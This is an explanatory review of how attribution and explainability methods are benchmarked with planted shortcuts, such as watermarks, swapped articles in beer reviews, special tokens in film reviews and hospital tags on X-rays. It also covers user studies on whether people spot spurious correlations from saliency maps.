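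Gradient maps and methods that accumulate gradients from a baseline generally did better than methods such as Grad-CAM, which rely on coarse internal grids. Gradient maps often scored highest, but the baseline methods were more consistent across datasets. Gradient maps did better when Yang and colleagues ignored the sign of the attributions, and baseline methods did better when used to explain the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities. More visible triggers were not easier to locate, consistent with the lack of a general trend in the bird experiments.

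### Measuring each part's contribution

Instead of imposing a rule, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the one that the model has learned. For an input x made up of several parts, the contribution of part j is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when a bird loses its beak, the beak's contribution is 0.6. This works even if the model is often wrong, because the contribution describes the model and does not depend on the true label.

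They start from FunnyBirds, an existing dataset of computer-drawn birds in which a combination of parts, such as the beak, wings and tail, determines the class. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not unfamiliar, as it would be in an ordinary deletion test. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. They also turned each outline into a time series by recording its distance from the centre, point by point. A separate task uses inputs of three numbers. They measured how closely each method's scores matched the contributions, with 1 as a perfect match:

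| Data | Best match | Worst match |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |
| Outlines as time series | RISE, 0.52 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
| Three numbers | Gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |

RISE scores each part of an input by repeatedly hiding random sets of parts, and KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values from a sample of such sets.

In the task with three numbers, the gradient scored 0.98 largely because the ground truth is almost the gradient by definition. A number's contribution is the change in output when that number falls by one hundredth of its range, and a gradient measures the effect of a very small change. Integrated Gradients scored 0.64, but it explains a different quantity, the change in output between a baseline of zero and the input, and its attributions may be correct for that quantity.

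Removing parts one at a time also has trouble when either of two parts is enough for the decision, as with the tumour and the timestamp, because both contributions are then zero. The birds may well have this redundancy. Their 50 classes are a small selection from many possible combinations, so a few parts may be enough to identify a class. The formula measures exactly what happens when one part is removed, but calling the result the part's true contribution is a choice of definition.

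### Certainty against realism

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) directly compared results on artificial models with results on real ones. They built small networks by hand for several kinds of rule, trained other networks on the same data, and applied the same attribution methods to both.

In one rule, some features cancel the effect of others. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests that a patient is at lower risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. On this rule, the mean squared error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 for the handmade network and 0.060 for the trained ones, so testing only the handmade network would exaggerate the method's weakness. In the handmade network, the cancelling feature pushes a unit to a point where its gradient is zero, so neither feature gets credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread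 the cancellation over many units, which makes the problem less severe.

Elsewhere the methods usually did worse on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues expected this, because a trained network follows the intended rule only approximately and the ground truth describes the rule. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the network, not the attribution method. Kim and colleagues suggest that scores on SMERF are roughly an optimistic upper limit on performance in real tasks. The stadium backgrounds support this, but the cancellation result shows that an artificial model can also be unusually hard to explain.

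Knowing a model's rule for certain is most useful for finding outright mistakes. In one handmade network, some features have no effect on the predicted class, so any attribution to them is wrong. The DeepLIFT implementation in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9 on this network. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a step that the library applied to the wrong output, and the error fell to zero after they corrected it. In a trained network, researchers might have mistaken the same attributions for a surprising discovery about the data.

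In another handmade network, the output depends on a feature being zero, much as a heart rate of zero matters in medicine. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gave an average error of 11.9, because the product is zero whenever the feature is. Integrated Gradients had no measurable error. This is a simple form of the problem with missing watermarks, and because the network's rule is known, the error must come from the attribution method.

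Lee and colleagues also trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds, with every shape equally common on every background. Integrated Gradients put 95% of its attribution on the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% for a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer more readily uses distant parts of the image. If so, the lower share may accurately describe the transformer, but it could also be a fault in the attribution method. Swapping the backgrounds behind the shapes would help tell which explanation is right.

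## Planted words in reviews: scoring attributions over text

In text, an experimenter can plant an artifact by swapping or inserting words. Sarpong and Commey point out that a planted shortcut, unlike human annotations, gives a known answer about what the model relies on. Zhou and colleagues planted shortcuts in beer reviews with random labels, as in the main bird experiments.

### Attention on "a" and "the"

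They took 12,000 reviews from the BeerAdvocate dataset and gave each one a random label. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative reviews. Nothing else in a review predicts its label.

Swapping words in place also accounts for models that rely on a word's absence. A model may detect only "the" and predict "negative" when it is missing, but "the" could only have appeared where the articles are. The joint effective region is therefore all the articles in the review, whatever its label.

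Zhou and colleagues first tested attention, a component of many text models that some researchers read as an attribution. Their network reads the review in both directions and produces a vector hᵢ for each word. It computes a score bᵢ from each vector and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ)

The final layer receives the weighted sum of the vectors, Σ aᵢhᵢ. A word with a large weight contributes more to this sum, so its weight can seem to measure its importance.

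The model was over 97% accurate but put only 8.6% of its attention on articles. Articles make up 7.9% of the words, so equal attention to every word would have given them almost as much. In plots of single reviews, articles stood out at most from the words right next to them.

One reason may be that the weights apply to vectors, not words. The vector for "beer" in "the beer" also carries information about the words around it, so the network can get information about "the" from the vector for "beer". In that case the weights describe the computation correctly but shouldn't be read as scores for words. A developer looking at the plot would still wrongly conclude that the model was relying on the word "beer".

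### When only half of the articles count

In a harder version, Zhou and colleagues split each review at its midpoint. The articles in one half followed the label as before. For the other half, they picked "a" or "the" at random and changed every article to that word. A good attribution should highlight the articles that depend on the label and ignore the random ones, even though both use the same words.

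They trained each model eleven times, always with over 97% accuracy. The table shows the average share of attention, with the share of words in brackets:

| Articles that carry the label | Attention on these | On the other articles | On other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% (7.9%) | none | 89.7% (92.1%) |
| First half only | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) | 78.2% (92.1%) |
| Second half only | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4% (92.1%) |

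When the second half carried the label, both kinds of article received a share of attention about three times their share of the words. Attention was higher on articles in general but did not separate the informative ones from the rest.

Across all eleven runs on the first-half version, the models put an average of 15.9% of their attention on the right articles, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. The first model put its attention exclusively on those articles, but it was probably a lucky exception, since one run at about 93% and ten at about 8% would produce these figures. Someone who had trained only that model would have wrongly concluded that attention works, and checking accuracy would not have revealed the mistake, because accuracy was high in every run.

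### Rationales, precision and recall

In a rationale model, a selector reads the whole review and picks some words, called the rationale, and a classifier receives only those words. The explanation is thus part of the model, and a word outside the rationale cannot affect the classifier directly. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions. One trains the selector with reinforcement learning, and the other replaces the selector's yes-or-no choices with a smooth approximation during training.

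A rationale has no degrees of importance, so they scored it with two measures from information retrieval. If F is the set of selected words and C the set of articles that carry the label, then

precision = |F ∩ C| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ C| / |C|

Selecting the whole review gives perfect recall but very low precision. The best possible scores depend on how many words the selector picks, which Zhou and colleagues controlled with a penalty during training. If articles make up 7.9% of the words and the selector picks 7%, precision can reach 100% but recall only 89%. If it picks 15%, recall can reach 100% but precision only 53%.

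When all the articles carried the label, the rationales were close to these limits at every selection rate from 7% to 15%, except those from the model with the smooth approximation at the lowest rate. At that rate, the model tended to pick the first few words of each review, which included some articles but missed many others, though it was still over 97% accurate.

That is possible because all the articles in a review are the same word. In a review with eight articles, a selector that passes on a single "the" gives the classifier all the information it needs. Recall is then only 12.5%, but the rationale correctly shows what the classifier used. Low recall shows that a rationale leaves out other words that would have served equally well, which matters to someone cleaning the dataset, but it does not prove that the rationale is wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat high recall as desirable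 but require only that a rationale contain at least one article.

When only half of the articles carried the label, the rationales consisted almost entirely of articles, but often the wrong ones. The reinforcement-learning version in particular missed informative articles and selected uninformative ones, so its precision was well below the limit. Zhou and colleagues consider this worse than selecting ordinary words, because a reader will assume that the extra articles influenced the prediction. They add that the classifier ignores these articles. Its accuracy only partly supports this, because the extra articles rarely change the answer but may still change the score. Training also puts little pressure on the selector to leave them out. Once the selector has passed one informative article to the classifier, further informative ones hardly improve accuracy, and the penalty depends only on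 the number of words.

### When the selection itself is the signal

Requiring even one article in the rationale is too strict for negative reviews. Suppose the classifier predicts "positive" if its input contains "the" and "negative" otherwise. The selector must then pass on a "the" from every positive review, but it can pass on any words from a negative review. A rationale without an article would be correct for a negative review, because the prediction depends on the absence of "the".

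The selector can also create a signal that is not in the data. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a selector that includes a full stop in the rationale of positive beer reviews and leaves it out for negative ones. Full stops are equally common in both, but the classifier learns to treat a selected full stop as "positive" and a missing one as "negative". In the experiment with articles, a selector could read "a" or "the" itself and pass the label to the classifier in this way, leaving no article in the rationale for either label. Zhou and colleagues mention such concerns but did not find the problem in their models.

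Liu and colleagues chose their example by hand, and their evidence for how often this happens is mixed. They trained a selector to pick a random 10% of each review, regardless of its label. A classifier trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. So the fragments contained little sentiment, and the first classifier must have found some other pattern in them. But that classifier did not generalise well to new reviews, so part of the 95% may be memorisation.

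### Special tokens in a sixth of the data

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the original task and added a shortcut to it. They used three datasets: SST2 (short sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full film reviews, about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments (9% of them toxic). They copied some of the texts in each dataset, inserted new, meaningless tokens (words or parts of words) at random positions in the copies, and added the copies to the dataset. This made the datasets 20% larger, so the planted texts were a sixth of the total.

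The tokens set the label in one of three ways:

- **Single token:** "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the class.

For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted just one of the tokens into some of the original texts and kept the label unchanged. Two of them, Filippova and Ebert (2022), give an example in a blog post with the same title as the paper, using the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets class 0, while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label, 1.

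Two tests check that the model uses the shortcut. On a test set in which every text contains the shortcut, the model should be close to 100% accurate. A second model, trained only on the original data, should get 50% on the same test set. The lowest accuracy on the first test was 99.7% for BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, and 99.8% for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence. The models trained only on the original data all got 50%.

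The 50% result mainly confirms that the experimenters built the data correctly. They chose the tokens at random, so a model that doesn't use them can't be expected to do better than chance, just as a bird expert couldn't when the bird labels were random. Given this, the first model's near-perfect accuracy shows that it uses the tokens.

### Why a missing "#1" does not mean class 0

A model could pass the first test without using "#0" if it answered 1 whenever it found "#1" and 0 otherwise. The original reviews prevent this because they contain neither token. The rule would label them all 0 and get about half of them wrong in the two film datasets, where half are positive. Adding the shortcuts lowered accuracy on the original test sets by only 0.6 points or less on average.

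A model might also answer 1 if it finds "#1" and otherwise judge the review by its sentiment. This would work on the original reviews, but the sentiment of a review with "#0" matches its new label only half the time, so accuracy on the planted reviews would be about 75%. A model that scores above 99% must therefore be using "#0".

The argument is weaker for the toxicity data. Most comments are harmless, so a model that ignored "#0" and read the rest of the comment would still be right about most comments containing the token and about 95% of comments overall. The actual models did better, but for a typical harmless comment with "#0", the answer would be the same without the token. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results on test sets in which the shortcut always reverses the original label and the comment's own content therefore points to the wrong label.

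The single tokens inserted into original texts prevent another shortcut in the token-in-context design. A model could otherwise learn that the third token without "#1" means class 0, and never use "#0". This rule fails because some original texts contain the third token with neither "#0" nor "#1" and keep their original labels.

If every training text contained either "#0" or "#1", these safeguards would fail. A model that detected only "#1" would classify every text correctly and pass both tests. Its evidence for class 0 would be the absence of "#1", which could have been anywhere in the text, just as a network that detects only T's calls everything else an L. The benchmark would still require "#0" at the top of the ranking, and would penalise a method that correctly gave it no importance. The beer reviews avoid this problem, although almost every one contains "a" or "the", because the two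 words are alternatives in the same positions.

### Precision at k and mean rank

Bastings and colleagues scored the order in which a method ranks the tokens. If the shortcut has k tokens, then

precision@k = (number of shortcut tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

averaged over the test texts. Here k is 1 or 2. It equals the number of correct tokens, so precision and recall are the same. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens. If they are in places 1 and 40, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 40.

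Precision and mean rank can lead to different conclusions. On toxic comments with a single token, the LSTM's gradients had a precision of only 0.37 but a mean rank of 2, so a developer who checked the top few words would usually find the token. Averaging the numbers in each gradient instead of taking their overall size raised precision to 0.59 but worsened the mean rank to 6. Like intersection over union, neither measure accounts for the size of the scores.

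These are some of the precision results, with one of the better configurations of each method for each network, except where the table says otherwise:

| Network and method | SST2, single token | SST2, in context | SST2, ordered pair | IMDB, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
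| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Random rankings scored 0.10 or less. No method was best for both networks. The plain gradient was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it usually found only one token of each pair. Every method in the table found single tokens in the LSTM at least 95% of the time on SST2. The LSTM also has an attention layer, so attribution to the input words can succeed on the kind of model where attention weights failed. However, one unusual token may be easier to find than many ordinary articles.

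### Settings that change the result

Each token enters BERT as a vector of 768 numbers, so its gradient also has 768 numbers, which the method must reduce to one score. It can take their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, or their average, in which positive and negative numbers cancel. For a gradient of (3, −3), the norm is 4.2 and the average is 0. On BERT, the best method in the table and one of the worst differ only in this choice.

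The average also has a sign, and the ranking places large negative scores last. On IMDB reviews with a single planted token, averaging ranked the token first in 41% of cases, but its mean rank was 132, so it must have ranked about 223rd on average in the other 59%. A random order gave a mean rank of 120, which suggests the reviews had roughly 240 tokens, so in those cases the planted token was usually near the bottom. The method seems to have detected the token but often given it the wrong sign, and ranking by absolute value would probably have found it much more often.

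For Integrated Gradients on BERT, the baseline mattered most. With a baseline of zeros, precision on single planted tokens in SST2 was 0.29, the same as for gradient × input. It rose to 0.71 with BERT's mask token as the baseline, probably because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so shrinking the vectors towards zero hardly changes what the later layers receive. Using ten times as many steps between baseline and input made almost no difference. Explaining probabilities instead of raw scores lowered precision from 0.69 to 0.27 on toxic comments with a single planted token.

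On IMDB reviews with ordered pairs, LIME's precision on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 altered copies of each text to 0.70 with 1,000, then levelled off. LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, perhaps because BERT had not seen the mask token during fine-tuning.

Filippova and Ebert recommend the gradient's L2 norm for checking BERT classifiers for simple word shortcuts. Its advantage is large and appears in all three datasets, but each result comes from a single trained model. That is a risk because in the attention experiments, one run in eleven looked nothing like the others. BERT is also small by current standards. *XAI-Units*, by Lee and colleagues, includes a similar test for large language models. The test measures the share of attribution that falls on a trigger planted in the text.

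### Finding shortcuts that nobody planted

A ranking of words cannot show every kind of shortcut. For example, a model that compares two sentences may rely on how many words they share, which no single word represents. Without using attribution maps, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for such shortcuts in existing datasets and tests whether a model uses them. Its main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

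1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns as short computer programs, such as "the second sentence contains a negation".
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a label, and repeat the check on separate data.
3. A screening step asks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.

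If p is the classifier's probability for the associated label, the effect of the pattern is

Δp = p(after the edit) − p(before the edit)

A clearly negative average means that the classifier relied on the pattern. Of ten patterns in MNLI, nine had a clearly negative average on BERT. Only six of those nine did on RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative, although both networks learned from the same data. Removing word overlap, for example, lowered the probability of "implies" by up to 15 points.

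Ravuru and Srivastava also point to the pattern that failed on both networks despite having the strongest association with its label. This pattern is less convincing evidence that a network can ignore a strong correlation, because its average effect was −7.4 points, larger than that of two patterns that passed on BERT. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm the effect.

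None of the patterns tested on film reviews passed. They were lists of sentiment words, such as "bad" and "worst", and removing the words changed the probability by less than one point on average. An attribution to "bad" could still be correct, because the edits kept the review's sentiment and other words could supply the same evidence. The test shows only that the classifier does not depend on those exact words when the meaning stays the same.

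The edits are also less precise than inserting a token. They may change other properties of the sentence. When several patterns occur together, the edit removes them all, so Δp can overstate the effect of each. In a check of 100 edited examples, 94 kept the correct label.

Because the patterns are programs, they can check for the absence of words as easily as their presence. One of the ten is true when exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", so it depends partly on the other sentence having none of these words. Removing this pattern lowered BERT's probability of "contradicts" by 8.6 points on average, but that figure does not separate the effect of the word's presence in one sentence from its absence in the other. Adding "never" to the sentence that lacks it, while keeping the correct label, would test the effect of absence more directly.

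## Hospital tags on X-rays: when the reader does not know the artifact

A benchmark with a planted artifact includes a mask that marks the right answer, but a developer who receives an unfamiliar network has no such mask and must notice that something in the attribution maps looks wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations make this possible. In their example, an engineer has to check a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and she doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag that appears on some of the images.

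They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added an artifact to the training images of one class in each dataset: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, that class was "pre-puberty".

### The spurious score

The labels stayed as they were, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a network uses the tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore added the artifact to images that lacked it and recorded how the answers changed. If the artifact goes with class j, then

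spurious score = P( f(x with artifact) = j | f(x without artifact) ≠ j )

where f is the network's answer. Suppose a network assigns 160 untagged hand X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes its answer to "pre-puberty" for 144 of them, the score is 144/160, or 0.9.

They call a network "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for one of the artifacts, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for all three artifacts and every class. This separates the two groups clearly, but a real network could easily score somewhere in between.

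A high score is strong evidence about images from other classes, because the tag overrides the bones there. On a pre-puberty X-ray, the network may use both the tag and the bones, as with the birds on sky, but the benchmark's mask still marks only the tag as relevant.

### Comparing the maps

Four measures compare maps from the two kinds of network, all using SSIM, the index of visual similarity from the bird and dog experiment:

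| Measure | Map | Compared with | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known artifact (K-SSD) | Spurious network, artifact present | Mask of the artifact | High |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Spurious network, artifact absent | Normal network, artifact absent | Low |
| False alarm (FAM) | Normal network, artifact present | Spurious network, artifact present | Low |
| False alarm against the mask (FAM-GT) | Normal network, artifact present | Mask of the artifact | Low |

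The cause-for-concern measure represents a developer who sees only images without the artifact. If the spurious network's maps look like a normal network's, nothing in them will alert her. As a rough guide, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Method | Tag: K-SSD | Tag: CCM | Tag: FAM | Tag: FAM-GT | Blur: K-SSD | Blur: CCM | Blur: FAM |
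|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can find a tag the tester already knows about. The last tag column weakens this conclusion, because the maps of normal networks, which ignore the tag, also matched its mask fairly well. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the mask slightly better (0.76) than those of spurious networks (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

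*Feature salience* quantifies the same problem. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in how much attribution the watermark's area received, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2% to 3%.

Guided Backpropagation had the highest known-artifact score for the tag in all three datasets, so it would rank first on that score alone. But its maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers, which would explain why its other scores are high too.

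The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them to show that the maps give no sign of an unknown tag. But for three of the four methods, the scores lie between 0.32 and 0.42 across the datasets, which is weak or barely more than weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps of the two networks did differ. They do not compare two normal networks trained from different random weights. If those also score about 0.37, the difference has nothing to do with the tag. Even a difference caused by the tag would help only a developer who had a normal network to compare with.

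The paper's results for blur appear inconsistent. Every method has a low known-artifact score, between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three datasets, but the paper's appendix also lists a second set of scores for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. Those range from 0.49 to 0.92 for blur, close to the 0.62 to 0.92 for the tag, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. It is plausible that attribution maps miss blur, since a blurred background has no outline to draw a viewer's attention, but it is uncertain given these scores.

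### Looking where the artifact is

If a developer wants to confirm that a network uses a visible artifact, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on images that contain the artifact, for the class it correlates with. For the hand X-rays, the developer would explain the "pre-puberty" score on tagged images. This advice is sensible because most attribution methods can highlight only what is in the image.

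The advice assumes that the developer already suspects the tag, but she may come across it by chance. If a fifth of the images have a tag, a random sample of 20 will include at least one with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. When an artifact is this common, noticing it is easier than deciding whether a highlighted tag means that the model relies on it. Once she notices the tag, she can settle that without a map by adding the tag to other images and computing the spurious score.

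A reader may never see a rare artifact. If 1% of the images have a tag, a random sample of 20 will include a tagged image only 18% of the time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* therefore combines the maps of many images into a table that lists the attribution to each kind of object or region, and reports that this reveals shortcuts in only a small fraction of images. The table can list an artifact only if the software that divides the images into regions isolates it. When Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms on their own images, the algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of cases and did not work for stripes or blur.

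### When the tag is missing

The spurious score and the advice both concern what happens when the tag is present. Consider two networks:

- Network A answers "pre-puberty" if there is a tag or if the bones look right for that stage.
- Network B answers "pre-puberty" only if there is a tag.

Adding a tag to an X-ray always makes both networks classify it as pre-puberty, so both have a spurious score of 1. But network A classifies an untagged pre-puberty X-ray correctly, while network B assigns it to another class because the tag is missing. A tester could distinguish the networks by removing the tag from pre-puberty images and counting how many each network then assigns to another class. Adebayo and colleagues do not report this count.

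Following their advice would not reveal the difference either, because a correct map for "pre-puberty" on a tagged image can highlight the tag for both networks. To find out whether the tag lowers the scores of the other classes, the developer would need to map those scores on tagged images, which Hesse and colleagues call non-target attribution. The cause-for-concern measure uses untagged images, but it records only whether the maps of two networks differ, not whether they mark the place where the tag would be.

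With five classes, a correct map might show little where a tag is missing. If the classes are equally common and every pre-puberty image has a tag, a missing tag raises the probability of each other class only from 20% to 25%. With two classes, a missing tag would mean that the image belongs to the other class.

Similarly, for methods that rank training images by their influence on a prediction, Adebayo and colleagues advise starting from a test image that contains the artifact. The sheep example from Bacha and George suggests that this isn't always necessary, since a test image without the red square led to training images that had it. A misclassified image without the artifact may therefore be a good place to start.

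### Fifty-four people and a company that sells dog classifiers

Both groups of measures use a formula in place of a developer. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) also ran a study with 54 people recruited through a university mailing list. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each network, they saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps. They then rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

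The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. One of the five test conditions used a normal network, and the others were:

- a network trained on random labels
- a network whose last layer had random weights
- a normal network shown breeds it had never learned
- a network trained with a different background for each breed, such as a canyon for beagles and a road for pugs

Participants firmly rejected the first three of these, mainly because the predictions were wrong. The background network's predictions were presumably right, because its test images had the same backgrounds as its training images. With gradient maps, the average rating fell from 3.88 for the normal network to 2.35 for the background network. With SmoothGrad, it fell from 3.77 to 1.98, but with Integrated Gradients, it rose slightly, from 2.81 to 3.05. Most participants said the maps did not highlight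 what they expected, but some still recommended the network.

The finding that people rely mainly on predictions thus comes from defects that made the predictions visibly wrong. When the predictions did not help, two of the three methods seem to have made people more suspicious. The maps' contribution is unclear, because no group saw the predictions without them, and a series of beagles in the same canyon looks suspicious even without a map.

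### Two hundred people, half of them warned

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned them to two groups and told only one group about possible artifacts. Participants again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

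| Explanation | Not told: normal | Not told: spurious | Told: normal | Told: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about possible artifacts and had TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. The paper concludes that none of the methods works for people who have not been told about artifacts. That is right if working means getting people to reject a flawed network, since a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. But the maps had some effect. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was one point lower for the spurious network than for the normal one, and there was no such difference when participants saw only predictions.

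The warning made no difference to the median ratings with SmoothGrad, possibly because people who know about tags still have to judge whether a tag is bright enough to matter. TCAV's separate score for each concept is easier to read, but someone must first think to test the tag. When Adebayo and colleagues compared only the scores for medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not tell spurious networks from normal ones.

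### A classifier in place of the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the similarity measures are at fault. They constructed maps for a simple task, distinguishing hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the artifact. Perfect maps scored 1.000 on the known-artifact measure and 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure, while maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues had reported an SSIM below 0.00023 for two images of random noise, so the two papers probably scaled their images differently, which is another reason not to read much into any single SSIM value.

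Cardozo and colleagues ask instead whether anything in the maps distinguishes the two kinds of network:

1. For each artifact, train 100 spurious and 100 clean networks from different random weights.
2. Compute explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

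The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means the classifier found no usable information. Because the score is an accuracy, it can be used to compare different kinds of explanation. On the constructed examples, the score was 0.82 for perfect maps and 0.51 for noise.

They then tested Integrated Gradients on two collections of computer-generated shapes, with a square in the top left corner, a stripe near the left edge, or noise over the whole image. These are the results for the simpler collection, dSprites:

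| Artifact | Its own class, present | Its own class, absent | Other classes, present | Other classes, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Stripe | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Noise | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

On the other collection, 3dshapes, every score was at least 0.98, even for images of other classes without the artifact. Cardozo and colleagues point out that a person looking at those maps would see no obvious sign of a problem.

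The second column is relevant to networks that rely on absence, because a missing square should matter most in the class that normally has one. But a score of 0.84 does not show that the maps marked the empty corner, because the classifier could have used any difference between the two groups of maps, including how they marked the shape itself. The perfect maps are also incomplete, because they mark the place of a missing stripe only in hearts. A network that outputs "oval" whenever the stripe is missing would rely on that place in ovals too.

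The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues ask whether a person would notice the problem, while Cardozo and colleagues ask whether the maps contain the information at all. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier also learned from the maps of 70 networks that rely on the artifact, and a developer facing an unknown artifact has no such collection. Training the classifier on networks that rely on squares and testing it on networks that rely on stripes would be closer to the developer's situation.

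*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) measured the gap between the information in an explanation and what people can use by giving programs and people the same explanations. One task was to decide whether a dataset of adults' incomes contained an error, in which the average age replaced the real age of some high earners. With SHAP scores for 1,000 adults, the program was right every time, while people averaged 67%. With LIME, the figures were 76% and 48%. Guessing would give about 50%. The program's accuracy correctly predicted that SHAP would help people more than LIME, but greatly overstated how much each would help. The people had also practised on 15 examples with feedback, which isn't possible when the artifact is unknown.

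### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies give little reason to expect people to find unknown artifacts from maps alone. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to compare Layer-wise Relevance Propagation maps from a fair and a biased face-recognition network. The biased networks had learned from data in which either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces always looked straight ahead. When dark-skinned faces had the restricted pose, people favoured the fair network 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When light-skinned faces had it, people chose the biased network 58.1% of the time. This test is hard because the bias comes from poses missing from the training data, so there is no tag for a map to highlight.

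Bad maps can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 people, including one in which participants learned to predict the answers of a biased husky and wolf classifier. Uninformative maps made their predictions worse.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of studies with attribution maps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the explanation's features had surprisingly little effect. This fits the 2020 study, in which people judged networks mainly by their predictions. It also suggests that a modest lead on a benchmark may not matter to people who use the maps.

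People do better when they know what a correct explanation looks like. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) showed participants correct and wrong explanations in debugging sessions. They found that the participants' feedback was satisfactory overall and that the order of the explanations had only a small effect on its quality. This task is closer to checking for a known tag than to discovering an unknown one.

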